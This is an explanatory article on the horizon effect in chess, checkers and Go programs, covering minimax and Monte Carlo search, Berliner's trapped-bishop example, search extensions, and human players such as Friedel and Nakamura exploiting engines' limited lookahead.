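# The Horizon Effect and Exploits That Lie Beyond a Search's Reach

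## How game programs look ahead, and three ways a loss escapes them

The horizon effect is an error that game-playing programs make because they can look only so far ahead. The chess programmer Hans Berliner named it in 1973. A program works through sequences of possible moves, stops somewhere in each one, and estimates who is winning at that point. If a loss lies beyond the stopping point, the estimate doesn't account for it. The effect does the most damage when the program has a way to delay the loss. A useless sacrifice can push the loss past the stopping point, so the program wrongly judges that the sacrifice prevented it. An opponent who understands the effect can set up a loss that the program detects too late.

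Programmers measure search depth in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so White's move and Black's reply make two plies. A sequence of moves is called a line, and the point where the search stops along a line is called the horizon.

### Minimax and the depth limit

A game tree has the present position at its root and branches to every position that a legal move can produce, then to the positions after each reply, and so on to the end of the game. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 legal positions, few enough for a computer to list, while chess has about 10^47 and Go about 10^170 (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). A chess program therefore cuts the tree off at some depth and evaluates the positions there. In older programs, the evaluation is a weighted sum of features such as the pieces each side has left, their freedom to move and the safety of the king. A higher number is better for the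 program.

Minimax is the procedure that turns these numbers into a choice of move. Suppose the program has three moves, A, B and C, the opponent has three replies to each, and the search stops after two plies. With the numbers that Plaat uses, the tree looks like this:

| Program's move | Evaluations after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
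| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth only 1, even though one reply to it leads to a 6. The program then takes the best of the three values and plays B. In a deeper tree, the same calculation runs upward from the last positions to the root, taking the minimum wherever the opponent moves and the maximum wherever the program does.

The program does not check whether the nine evaluations are correct. Suppose the position that scored 3 after move B leads to the forced loss of a rook two plies later, so its true value is −5. Then B is also worth −5, and the program should have chosen A or C. It still plays B because it searches only two plies, and a four-ply search would have found the loss.

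Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax with less work, because it abandons a move as soon as one reply shows that the move is no better than one already examined. In the table, once the program has found that B is worth 2, it can reject C after the first reply, which is worth 1, without examining the other two. In the best case, alpha-beta examines about a thousand final positions where minimax would examine a million, so a program can search twice as deep in the same time.

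### Monte Carlo tree search

This design suits chess, where a capture or checkmate changes the evaluation abruptly and a search of moderate depth can often find it. It worked badly for Go, where a position offers around 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and the consequences of a move typically lie beyond the horizon. Plaat also recounts that nobody found a fast formula for counting territory. From 2006 Go programs turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play one at a time and leaves most of them out. Early versions finished each line by playing random moves to the end of the game, then averaged the results.

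Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced the random moves with a neural network. Their program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For any position, its network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. The parts that produce them are usually called the policy network and the value network, although they are mostly the same network. A move's prior is the probability the policy network gives it before any search. In the paper on AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, Silver (2016) explained that a search needs the value estimate to reduce the depth of the tree, since the program need not play a line out to the end, and the policy to reduce its breadth.

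KataGo, an open-source Go program, searches in much the same way. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes a tree that grows by repeated descents from the root, which Go players call visits. At each position, a formula selects a move, favouring moves with a good average result so far, a high prior and few earlier visits. When the descent reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it. The value network estimates who is winning there, and the program includes that estimate in the average of every position along the path. After some hundreds or thousands of visits, the program generally plays the move at the root with the most visits. This arrangement is still current. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as using its policy to guide exploration and its value estimate to evaluate the position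 where each line ends.

Each line in a tree that grows like this has its own horizon. The search can run twenty or thirty plies down a line that both networks favour and stop after one ply on the move next to it. This selectivity is deliberate and effective. According to DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero searches about 60 thousand chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading alpha-beta engine, searches roughly 60 million. Silver and Hubert's team reported a 100-game match between the two in which AlphaZero did not lose a game.

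Monte Carlo tree search also differs from minimax in that it averages the results of all visits to a move. Minimax gives a move the value of the opponent's best reply, however many other replies are harmless. With averaging, a refutation that has received 2 of 500 visits barely lowers the move's value, which falls only as the refutation receives more visits.

### Groups, liberties and ko

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A single stone has four liberties in the open, three at the edge and two in the corner. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and removes its stones. Under the scoring that Wu describes, each point that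 a player occupies or surrounds at the end counts one, so capturing a forty-stone group shifts the margin by about eighty points, because one side loses forty and the other gains forty.

A living group is one that the opponent can never capture. It usually has two eyes, which are separate empty spaces inside the group. The opponent can fill an eye only if that move takes the group's last liberty, and a group with two eyes always has another liberty left. A dead group can neither make two eyes nor escape, even if its owner moves first, but its stones stay on the board until the opponent captures them or the game ends. If a dead group has eight liberties, the attacker needs eight moves to capture it. With the defender's moves in between, that takes fifteen plies, so a search that stops after fourteen does not reach the capture.

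In some positions in Go, the two players could keep recapturing single stones from each other, repeating the same two positions forever. The ko rule prevents this by forbidding the immediate recapture. The blocked player must first make a threat elsewhere on the board that is serious enough to need an answer, and can recapture once the opponent has answered it. The opponent is then blocked and has to find a threat in turn. Each threat and answer adds two plies to the line, so a ko fight can put a decisive capture much further from the position where the search begins.

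### Three reasons a search misses a coming loss

The loss may lie deeper than the search goes. An extreme example comes from a 1990 match between Jonathan Schaeffer's checkers program Chinook and Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player. Chinook made a mistake on the tenth move, and Tinsley remarked at once, "You're going to regret that." The program's search reached the loss only after move 36, and Chinook resigned. Plaat reports that when Schaeffer went back over the game, he found that Tinsley had picked the only strategy that could win from that point, and had looked 64 moves ahead to do it.

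Delaying moves make this failure worse. David Eppstein's 1997 UC Irvine lecture notes, *Which nodes to search?*, describe a hypothetical chess program that searches seven plies and has a knight trapped in the corner. Giving up a pawn elsewhere postpones the knight's capture beyond the seventh ply, so the search counts only the lost pawn. The program gives up another pawn on the next turn for the same reason, and continues until it has lost pawns worth more than the knight, which is still captured.

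Searching deeper reliably finds a loss that is hidden only by its depth, but it takes much more computation. With 35 legal moves in each position, searching four plies deeper multiplies the number of final positions by 35^4, or about 1.5 million. Alpha-beta pruning at its best reduces that factor to 35^2, or 1,225.

A search can also miss a loss because it hardly examines the line that leads there, even when it searches deep enough. Wu notes that when the moves in a position have equal values, KataGo's formula distributes visits roughly in proportion to the priors. A reply with a prior of one in a thousand then gets about one visit in a thousand, and a line that needs two such moves gets about one in a million. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, measured a failure of this kind in chess with UCT, an older form of Monte Carlo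 tree search that has no neural networks. They gave the search positions where the opponent had a forced win five or seven plies long, and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed to find the win. A certain loss is −1 on their scale, but the search generally scored these positions above −0.15. With the seven-ply wins, it spent nearly 95 per cent of its time at depths beyond the end of the win, so the failure was not due to a lack of depth.

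Narrow search can also find traps that a complete but shallow search misses. *On Adversarial Search Spaces* deals with outright wins for the opponent, but *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) extends the idea to "soft traps", which cost the player an advantage but not necessarily the game. One of its chess positions contains a soft trap that becomes visible at a depth of nine. A complete two-ply search missed it, but sample games between two players who each looked two plies ahead revealed it.

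Extra search goes mostly to moves the program has already visited often, so ten times as much search may add only a handful of visits to the critical reply in a neglected line. But if those few visits return bad scores, the formula starts sending more visits to that reply, and the program's estimate can reverse quickly. Progress is therefore likely to come in jumps, and the amount of search needed for a jump is hard to predict from smaller searches.

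Finally, the search may reach the right line but misjudge the position where it stops. A formula that counts pieces will do this in the middle of an exchange, when one side has captured and the other is about to recapture. Chess programs handle this by playing out the captures before they evaluate, a step called quiescence search. A value network can go wrong in ways that are harder to anticipate. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of a game it was losing, often until one move before the decisive capture.

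Programs store the network's estimate of a position and reuse it, so returning to a misjudged position does not correct the error. Search helps only if it continues the line to a position that the network judges correctly. In Go, that happens at the latest when the stones are captured. Deeper search can even do harm, because minimax repeatedly takes maxima and so tends to select whatever the evaluation has overrated. Plaat says that this seldom happens in practice. However, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) constructs a family of artificial games, modelled on features of chess, in which Monte Carlo tree search makes worse decisions under a wide range of conditions when it looks further ahead.

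The three failures can occur together. In AlphaZero's kind of search, the average value helps decide where the visits go, so a network that overrates the victim's position after the opponent's best reply also steers visits away from that reply. Because a blunder looks the same on the board in every case, finding its cause requires inspecting the search tree to see whether any line reached the loss, how many visits the critical reply received and what estimate the network gave at the end of the line. The failures of chess engines, Go programs and language models that reason at length can all be classified this way, and how much extra search or reasoning would help depends on which of the three are involved.

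### How far ahead the victim needs to see

To escape a trap, the victim has to see the loss coming while it can still be avoided. The search therefore needs to cover the distance from the last saving move, the victim's last chance to play a move that still wins or avoids the loss, to the loss itself. Suppose an adversary at Go begins to encircle a group at move 50, the victim's last chance to rescue the group is at move 150, and the capture comes at move 165. A search at move 150 has to look about fifteen plies ahead, even though the adversary began the trap a hundred moves earlier. When the loss is the capture of a Go group, we can call this distance moves-to-capture.

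Ramanujan's team made the same separation in their definition of a trap. A player faces a level-*k* trap when some available move would give the opponent a forced win *k* plies long. A minimax search *k* + 1 plies deep finds the trap from that position, however the game reached it. Chinook's loss to Tinsley shows the opposite case, a short buildup followed by a distant loss. Ten moves into the game there had been little time to build anything, yet more than twenty moves later the loss was still beyond the reach of the program's search.

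A program searches again on every turn, and the loss gets closer as the adversary's plan advances. The program can miss the loss at first and still avoid it if the search finds the loss, and a move that prevents it, by the last turn when such a move exists. Detecting the loss after that doesn't help, however accurate the program's estimate becomes. Identifying that last turn generally takes hindsight, from a strong player or a much longer search.

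The number of moves to capture is also an upper limit on how deep the search has to go. If the evaluation recognises that a group is dead, the program can detect the loss while all the stones are still on the board. The search has to reach the capture itself only if the evaluation misjudges the group until then.

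## Berliner's trapped bishop, 1973

Since at least 1952, researchers had watched game programs throw material away to postpone a loss. Berliner (1973) gave the behaviour its lasting name, the horizon effect, in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. Its fullest early account came a year later in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974). Berliner wrote that the complete phenomenon had never had a name in the literature. However, a 1971 description of a program called Mr. Turk, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* page, informally called it the "Ostrich Effect".

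### A pawn for the bishop, then a rook

In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) retells Berliner's example in modern notation. A letter and a number name each square. B, R and N stand for bishop, rook and knight, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An x marks a capture, and three dots mark a move by Black.

White has a bishop on a4, and Black's pawn on b5 is attacking it. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then plays ...c4, attacking it with a second pawn, and it has nowhere safe to go. A human player sees at a glance that the bishop is lost. The program searches three plies and then runs a quiescence search, which plays out captures and nothing else. It examines these lines among others:

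| Line | Position after three plies | What the capture search adds | Result the program counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.Bb3 c4 2.(any other move) | Bishop on b3, attacked by the c4 pawn | Black takes the bishop | Bishop lost |
| 1.Bb3 c4 2.Bxc4 | White is a pawn ahead | Black's b-pawn takes the bishop | Bishop lost for a pawn |
| 1.e5 bxa4 2.exf6 | White has taken a knight in return | Nothing that changes the verdict | Good for White |
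| 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 | Bishop on b3, White a pawn behind | No capture wins the bishop | Pawn lost, bishop saved |

Pushing the e-pawn attacks the knight on f6, so Black can't simply take the bishop. Black's better reply is to take the pawn, so minimax gives 1.e5 the value of the last line in the table. The program plays 1.e5 because losing a pawn is better than losing a bishop.

The error comes from where ...c4 falls in the line. After 1.Bb3, ...c4 is the second ply, where the main search tries every legal move. The moves 1.e5 dxe5 delay it to the fourth ply, where the quiescence search has taken over. Although ...c4 wins a piece, it is a quiet move (it captures nothing), so the quiescence search never tries it.

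Black takes the pawn, and the program searches again from the new position. Now 2.Bb3 is the first ply and ...c4 the second, so the search finds that the bishop is still trapped. It then finds another diversion, 2.Rxd7, which gives up the rook for Black's bishop. After 2...Nxd7 3.Bb3, the search has again reached its three-ply limit. No capture wins the bishop on b3, so the program counts it as saved. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1, a bishop or knight 3 and a rook 5. White has lost three points by giving up the pawn and trading the rook for a bishop, as much as the trapped bishop is worth, and Black can still play ...c4 next.

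The program never adds up the material it has sacrificed. Each search starts from the current position, with that material already gone from every line, so the program only compares the next diversion with the loss of the bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a position in which they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

### Negative and positive horizon effects

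Berliner traced the fault to dividing the search into two parts that consider different moves. A program can sometimes push a problem out of the main search and into the quiescence search, which does not consider the critical move. If the resulting score is better than the accurate one, minimax will choose the line that produced it.

The trapped bishop is an instance of what Berliner called the negative horizon effect, in which the program creates "diversions which ineffectively delay an unavoidable consequence", or which make an unachievable one appear achievable. In the positive horizon effect, the program "prematurely grabs at a consequence" that it could impose later in a better form, or times its moves so that it seems to have achieved something it can't keep. The definitions overlap because both include gains that are not real, but the examples are easier to separate by whether the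 program is trying to avoid a loss (negative) or make a gain (positive).

One of the positive examples works much like the bishop example. A five-ply program has a knight that would stand well on e5, but Black can drive it away with a pawn move. In the line it chooses, the program exchanges a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks in four plies and puts the knight on e5 with the fifth. The search stops there, and the evaluation awards points for a strong central knight. On the next turn the search reaches the knight's forced retreat, but the program has already made the first pawn exchange.

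In another example, White takes a real gain too early. White has a pawn about to promote and can push it at once, forcing Black to give up a knight for it. That wins material, but White must then force checkmate with only a bishop and knight, which is difficult. White could instead play Be5 and then Bd4, which Black can't prevent, and get a new queen without allowing that trade. Berliner wrote that a five-ply search is not to blame for missing this. The program needs to allow for the possibility that a gain within reach may be available later on better terms, and to have some method for checking.

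Berliner's remedy for the negative effect was to use the same rules in both parts of the search and remove the fixed depth limit. The program would stop only where every term in its evaluation had settled, not just the material count. For instance, if the evaluation penalises a blocked bishop, the program should try to find out whether the bishop will stay blocked.

### The claim about master play

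According to the abstract of the 1973 paper, the structure of the most successful programs of the day "cannot be extended to play Master level chess". Berliner explained why in his thesis. Programs searched about five plies and had barely improved since Richard Greenblatt's program of 1967, which played slightly below the level of the median tournament player. Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, judged from experience that a master has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game. Every two extra plies multiplied the search time by about 20, so searching 14 plies instead of five would take roughly 700,000 times as long.

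Berliner proposed searching far fewer positions and analysing each more thoroughly. The resulting program, CAPS-II, considered only about 1.5 to 3 moves per position and regularly searched to a depth of 10 plies. It solved tactical problems its rivals couldn't, but Berliner acknowledged that it didn't play a good complete game.

The claim about master play lasted ten years, until Belle, a machine built at Bell Labs with special-purpose chess hardware, earned a US master rating in 1983 (Marsland, 1991, *Computer Chess and Search*). In 1980, Belle had convincingly beaten Chaos, one of the last selective programs, in a playoff for the world computer championship. Marsland considered that result perhaps the best evidence to date that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. In August 1989 another machine, Deep Thought, won a prize for reaching a rating of 2500, the level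 at which a player can reasonably hope to become a grandmaster.

Berliner took part in this reversal. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (Berliner, 1988) gives ratings for successive programs: about 1440 for Greenblatt's program, 1600 for early versions of Northwestern University's Chess 4, about 1900 for Chess 4 on a much faster computer, and 2203 for Belle, just above the 2200 required for a master. Berliner's own machine, Hitech, had reached an estimated 2405. It combined special hardware with pattern recognisers that supplied chess knowledge, so its success partly vindicated the earlier research programme. But Berliner now wrote that a machine's basic capability is "definitely related to its speed and the depth to which it can search".

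The mistake was to assume that deep search would require a prohibitive amount of computation. Faster hardware and better search methods removed much of that obstacle. The premise that strong play requires depth held up well, and Berliner still relied on it in 1988. He explained that players rated above 2500 could search deeper than Hitech, and that Hitech would probably remain inferior to them until it could match their depth. The horizon effect also outlasted the forecast. In 1991, Marsland called it an "unresolved defect" and said that all programs exhibited it.

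### Repairs and what they cost

Quiescence search was already standard when Berliner wrote, and it fixes the crudest errors, which come from stopping in the middle of an exchange. But it requires extra search at the end of every line, which by Berliner's account took up nearly all the running time of programs in the early 1970s.

Programmers mostly left quiet threats such as ...c4 out of the quiescence search. Brian Sheppard, whose company sold the Scrabble program Maven, explained why in *Horizon Effects in modern chess programs?*, a discussion begun by McCracken (1995). The best defence against a threat is often a quiet move of some other kind. If the quiescence search includes the threat but leaves out the defence, it reports losses that the defender could avoid. If it includes every possible defence, it becomes a full search and may not finish in time. Programmers therefore limited it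 to captures, promotions and some checks, accepted small positional errors, and left as much as possible to the main search.

A captures-only search can fail badly, even after a fairly deep main search. Marsland gives a position, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, in which a white bishop attacks Black's queen along the long diagonal and Black cannot move the queen to safety. Black can block the diagonal with four pawns in turn, but each time the bishop takes the pawn and attacks the queen again. Each pawn move and capture use two plies, so an eight-ply search ends just after the bishop takes the fourth pawn, with Black to move. A quiescence search normally lets the side to move decline all captures and keep the current score, so the program scores the position as if Black had lost four pawns but saved the queen.

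Greenblatt's program and the Northwestern program checked such results with little extra computation. Whenever the search found a new best line, they extended it by two plies to test whether its advantage survived. In Berliner's position, that is enough to reach ...c4 after 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 and show that the pawn sacrifice does not save the bishop. But Berliner pointed out that two extra plies reveal only a threat that needs one preparatory move, not one that needs two.

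Extensions are more selective, lengthening a line when it contains certain kinds of moves. Robert Hyatt, one of the programmers of Cray Blitz, the 1983 world computer champion, explained the usual ones in a forum post, *Re: What is horizon effect?* (Hyatt, 2006). Checks and captures are the most common delaying moves because the opponent has to answer them. A side whose queen is trapped, for example, can keep giving check until the search runs out of plies. A check extension makes the program search one ply deeper for every check in the line, and a recapture extension adds a ply when one side takes a piece and the other takes back.

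A check and its answer use two plies, but a one-ply extension restores only one, so each check still pushes the loss one ply closer to the horizon instead of two. Each extension also covers only certain kinds of move. In the bishop example, a recapture extension applies to 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 but not to 1.e5 dxe5, because Black's pawn is not recapturing anything. Neither the check extension nor the recapture extension applies to a quiet move that attacks a queen, even though the opponent must respond just as urgently.

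The extra plies also take time from the rest of the search. *Hoziron effect and extensions*, a post by a programmer using the name xr_a_y, reports that the engine Weini often failed because of delaying moves and intermediate checks. The programmer tested check and recapture extensions separately, both throughout the search and only in its main line. Every version made the engine slightly weaker in games with 20 seconds for 40 moves, though the programmer suspected that the extensions would do better with more time. An extension has to prevent enough errors to make up for the depth lost in other lines, and it may not do so in very fast games.

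With singular extensions, a program searches a move more deeply if it scores better than every alternative by a set margin, whether it is a capture, a check or a quiet move. This picks out many forced replies, since a forced reply is by definition much better than anything else. The program must search further to confirm that the alternatives are worse, but Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) reported that the method added little overhead and needed no chess-specific knowledge. They credited it, more than raw speed, for their program ChipTest's victory in the 1987 North American computer championship. Hitech adopted it soon afterwards.

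Singular extensions work only when the search's scores show that one move is clearly better than the alternatives. If a quiet reply wins a piece only beyond the horizon, it scores no better than the other replies and gets no extension. The method also doesn't extend the search when the opponent has two equally good answers to a delaying move, although the delay is just as futile.

In an ordinary search, both players draw on the same supply of plies, so White's diversions use up the plies that Black needs to carry out the threat. Muller (2006), replying in the same thread as Hyatt's post, described an engine that addresses this incentive to delay by giving each side its own budget. A delaying move counts against the budget of the player who makes it, but the opponent's forced reply doesn't count against either budget. A player with no budget left can only pass or make moves that the engine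 exempts from the budget.

Suppose the scheme gives White two plies and Black one in Berliner's position. 1.e5 uses one of White's plies, and Black's 1...dxe5 uses none if the engine recognises it as forced. 2.Bb3 uses White's second. Black still has a ply for ...c4, White has to pass, and the quiescence search takes the bishop, so the sacrifice does not push the loss beyond the search's horizon.

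This approach depends on recognising the forced reply. Muller measured how forcing a move is by adding the value of what it captures to the size of the threat it removes. To find the size of the threat, the engine compares the result of the move with the result of passing. The move 1...dxe5 scores highly because it wins a pawn and removes the attack on the knight. But a search that doesn't detect a threat also won't detect that a reply to it is forced, and will count that reply against the wrong player. Muller was still developing the engine and gave no results.

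### When depth cures the effect, and when it does not

Berliner remarked that it was fairly easy to construct examples of the effect at any depth. Two decades later, McCracken read the literature of the 1970s and found it hard to construct a meaningful example that would deceive a search of eight to ten plies or more. McCracken suggested that the material thrown away to delay a loss eventually exceeds the loss itself.

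Suppose a search needs *d* plies to find a loss of *L* points when nobody delays it. Each diversion sacrifices *c* points and, with the opponent's reply, adds two plies. Hiding the loss behind *n* diversions works only if the search is shallower than *d* + 2*n* plies, and it looks worthwhile only if *nc* is less than *L*. To hide the loss from a deeper search, the program must fit more diversions into a single line, where the sacrificed points add up. Once the search reaches *d* + 2(*L*/*c* − 1) plies, no number of diversions both hides the loss and sacrifices fewer than *L* points.

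In the bishop example, *d* is 3 and *L* is 3. If each diversion lost White only a pawn, a seven-ply search would be enough. With the diversions in Berliner's position, five plies are enough, because a search of that depth can hide the bishop's loss only by including both the pawn sacrifice and the exchange of rook for bishop. Together these lose three points, so they no longer appear worthwhile. The three-ply program made its mistake because it evaluated the two losses in separate searches.

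Friedel's article, first published in 1983, includes a position in which Black wins easily by letting a rook be captured. Many programs of the time tried to save the rook by giving up four pawns in succession, and ended with a draw. A modern engine finds a forced checkmate for Black within a second or two. To let readers see the old failure for themselves, Friedel limited an engine to a thousandth of a second per move, but it still won. Hyatt wrote in 2006 that the horizon effect was still present, but far less obvious than it had been at search depths of four or five plies.

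The same example shows a limit of the argument, which is that the calculation of *L* and *c* is only as good as the evaluation that supplies the numbers. Four pawns are worth four points and a rook five, so each sacrifice was reasonable by the program's count. But those pawns were going to decide the game, so Black gave away the win by sacrificing them.

Chess programmers have also disagreed about whether searching deeper everywhere is the right cure. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes a 1998 reply to Hyatt in which Amir Ban called general depth a poor way to limit the damage, and "not very effective either". Ban thought that exposure to horizon effects usually limited a program's strength more than its search depth did. The computation required supports part of his view. Searching two more plies everywhere took Berliner's contemporaries 20 times as much computation, while an extension searches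 deeper only on lines where a player might be delaying. However, general depth is more dependable because the programmer doesn't have to anticipate the kind of delay.

The argument for depth fails when *c* is zero. McCracken described two such cases but could not construct actual positions for them. In the first, Black has an unstoppable attack that needs a few quiet moves. White uses a piece to chase a valuable black piece, and each threat forces Black to use a move escaping. White loses no material however long the chase continues, so the attack stays beyond the horizon throughout. White may end up in a worse position than if the program had accepted the attack at once.

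The second case does more harm, because White could have stopped the attack by bringing one piece back to defend, but the program sends that piece on the chase. The chase pushes the attack beyond the search's depth and may even seem to improve White's position, but it uses up the last move that could have saved White. By the time the search finds the attack, the piece is on the wrong side of the board to defend.

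Deeper search still helps if the chase ends, because a search that continues past its end will find the attack. But there is no longer a depth that guarantees the program will reject the delay solely because of what it gives up. Sheppard replied to McCracken that such errors did occur in programs searching eight plies or more, particularly against people strong enough to steer the game towards them.

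People sometimes cite a 1993 game as an example of the horizon effect in a much stronger machine. *24 February 1993*, a forum post by JBNielsen, a programmer who had helped Danish players prepare for IBM's Deep Blue, gives the moves of the machine's rapid game against Svend Hamann in Copenhagen. Deep Blue, playing White, stood better after 37 moves. It then took a pawn with 38.Rxf5, and a later engine check scored the resulting position as level. Hamann's reply took the white pawn in front of his a-pawn. Deep Blue could still have drawn with 39.Rf3, but it took another pawn with 39.Rxe5, and the a-pawn advanced and became a queen. Deep Blue had to give up its rook for the new queen and lost.

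JBNielsen reports that analysis after the games showed a few more seconds would have been enough to avoid the bad moves. This suggests that the loss lay just beyond the search's reach, but it doesn't fit Berliner's pattern of sacrificing material to postpone a loss, because Deep Blue was winning pawns. After 39.Rxe5, it gave two checks that sacrificed nothing and delayed the loss of the rook by four plies. Similar checks may have hidden the danger when it chose 39.Rxe5, but the post includes no search log that could settle the question.

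## Human players who exploited engines' horizons

In Berliner's trapped-bishop example, the program makes its mistake unprompted. An opponent who knows how the search works can cause the same mistake on purpose, as Friedel demonstrated in 1983 with an endgame that White should lose.

### Declining a free knight

White has a king on g2 and a bishop. Black has a king, pawns on b4 and c5, and a knight stuck on h1, where both of its exits are next to White's king. Taking the knight immediately loses, because after 1.Kxh1 Ke5 2.Kg2 Kd4 3.Bg8 c4, Black's king escorts the pawns and White can't stop them. White can draw only if the computer, playing Black, gives away both pawns.

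Friedel played the position against the Sensory 9, one of the most popular chess computers of the time, on level 3. The first move, 1.Kf3, moved the king away from the knight. The table counts plies from Black's reply.

| White's first move | Earliest capture of the knight | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.Kxh1 | Already captured | Plays 1...Ke5 and wins |
| A move that leaves the king on g2 | Second ply | Accepts the loss of the knight and wins with the pawns |
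| 1.Kf3 | Fourth ply, after 2.Kg2 | Sacrifices a pawn to delay the capture |

After 1.Kf3, the computer first considers 1...Ke5, which would win. The search then finds that White can go back to g2 and capture the knight. The computer plays 1...c4 instead, because 2.Bxc4 wins only a pawn and pushes the knight's capture beyond the horizon. White had declined to capture the same knight one move earlier, but the search doesn't take that into account.

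The computer's next move, 2...Ke5, is good. It prepares to answer 3.Kg2 with 3...Kd4, which attacks the bishop on c4 and appears to save the knight again. That line also happens to win for Black, so White must first move the bishop away with 3.Bg8. Now the search finds that 3...Kd4 loses the knight, and the computer plays 3...b3. After 4.Bxb3 Kd4 5.Kg2, Black has lost both pawns and will lose the knight too. The game is a draw because a king and bishop can't force checkmate.

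This failure comes from limited search depth. White's retreat delayed the loss by two plies, putting it close enough to the horizon for a pawn sacrifice to hide it. With the usual piece values, the arithmetic from Berliner's example implies that such sacrifices stop looking worthwhile at a depth of eight plies.

### Programs that look for traps

Friedel found the trap by hand. In 2006, Gordon and Reda proposed trappy minimax, an algorithm that searches for traps automatically. Fang, Chi and Jian combined it with alpha-beta pruning in *A Trappy Alpha-Beta Search Algorithm in Chinese Chess Computer Game* (2013). Most engines search to a depth of one ply, then two, then three, until time runs out. Ordinary minimax uses only the deepest scores, but trappy minimax also keeps the shallower ones because they indicate what a weaker opponent would see.

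In Fang and colleagues' example, the program considers a move that guarantees it a score of 6 if the opponent finds the right reply. The trap is another reply, which looks very attractive to the opponent at depths of three to nine plies but turns out to be considerably worse than the right one at ten.

The algorithm measures how tempting a trap is with a number *T* between 0 and 1. It compares *m*, the reply's score at the full depth, with *u*, its score one ply earlier, both from the opponent's side. If *u* is no higher than *m*, there is no trap and *T* is 0. Otherwise *T* rises with the gap between them, reaching 0.75 when the gap equals the size of *m* and 1 when it is four times as large. The algorithm multiplies *T* by what the program would gain from the mistake, scales the result down, and adds it to the move's ordinary score.

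Suppose a move guarantees the program 2 points, while the tempting reply scores +1 for the opponent at nine plies and −4 at ten. Then *T* is about 0.77, the extra gain is 2 points, and the trap is worth about 1.5 before scaling. If the program adds a tenth of that to the move's score, the total is about 2.15, so it will choose this move over a safer one worth 2.1.

Gordon and Reda's Othello program earned a higher rating against people online when it set traps than when it used plain minimax. The results against other programs are harder to interpret. In the results table from Fang's team, the trap-setting program won about 84 per cent of its games against minimax and 66 per cent against alpha-beta at the same depth, though their text gives the second figure as 83 to 86 per cent. Minimax and alpha-beta should have done about equally well, since they compute the same value. An opponent that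 searches every line to the same depth as the trap-setter should also normally see the trap, because its search starts one ply later. Fang's team accept that an opponent that searches every line more deeply is immune to the traps.

### Blocking the position

By the 2000s, people could no longer outcalculate the leading chess engines, so setting short traps for them was hopeless. Players turned to "anti-computer chess", which relied on advantages that grow too slowly for a search to detect. Keeping many pieces on the board helped, because more legal moves in each position make the search shallower. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, won two games this way in a 2002 match against Deep Fritz that ended 4–4. He lost the sixth game after sacrificing a piece for an attack, the kind of play engines defend against best.

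A more extreme method was to lock the pawns together so that neither side could make progress. Rooks need open lines, and in a locked position they may have none, so the defender can give up material and still not lose. Chess players use the term "fortress" for a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break.

Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, used this method against engines on the Internet Chess Club. In a February 2008 chess blog post, Mackenzie passed on a reader's report that Nakamura was deliberately giving up a piece or two, blocking the position and drawing. The computer was rated 3600 and Nakamura 3300. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 300 points lower is expected to score about 15 per cent of the points, so Nakamura gained rating points with every draw.

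### Why an engine gives up a pawn to avoid a draw

Those draws came from the fifty-move rule. A player can claim a draw if both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. An engine therefore counts the plies since the last capture or pawn move, and a player can claim the draw once the count reaches 100.

An engine that searches 20 plies sees nothing of this until the count reaches 80. Until then, it can shuffle its pieces and keep scoring the position as an advantage. Once the draw comes within the search, every line without a capture or pawn move ends in a score of zero. If the engine believes it is 1.5 points ahead, a pawn sacrifice that resets the count appears to leave it half a point ahead:

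| Choice near the limit | Engine's score | Result if the position is a fortress |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | 0.0 | Draw |
| Sacrifice a pawn and reset the count | +0.5 | A draw at best, possibly a loss |

The sacrifice works like a diversion in Berliner's example, but a single pawn move can postpone a draw under the fifty-move rule by a hundred plies instead of two. Sacrificing the pawn later scores about as well, so the engine tends to wait until just before the limit, which makes the mistake easy to anticipate.

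Mackenzie had seen this in a 2004 game against Fritz 7, which was set to play below full strength. Mackenzie had blundered twice, each time losing a rook for a bishop or knight, but had blocked the position by move 45. Fritz made 49 aimless moves and then pushed a pawn with 94.b3. It made 48 more and pushed another with 142.d5, then conceded the draw on move 192. Neither pawn move harmed Fritz's position. An engine that has run out of safe pawn moves must either accept a draw or make a move that damages its own position.

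### Nakamura against Rybka, 2008

Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of the day, in a game with three minutes for each side and no added time. Copeland writes in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* that Nakamura began with a dubious opening, the Grob Defence, but did not try to play sharply. He let Rybka gain space by advancing its pawns until they had blocked the whole board. He then offered both rooks in exchange sacrifices. Rybka took the material, which raised its score, but still had no way through.

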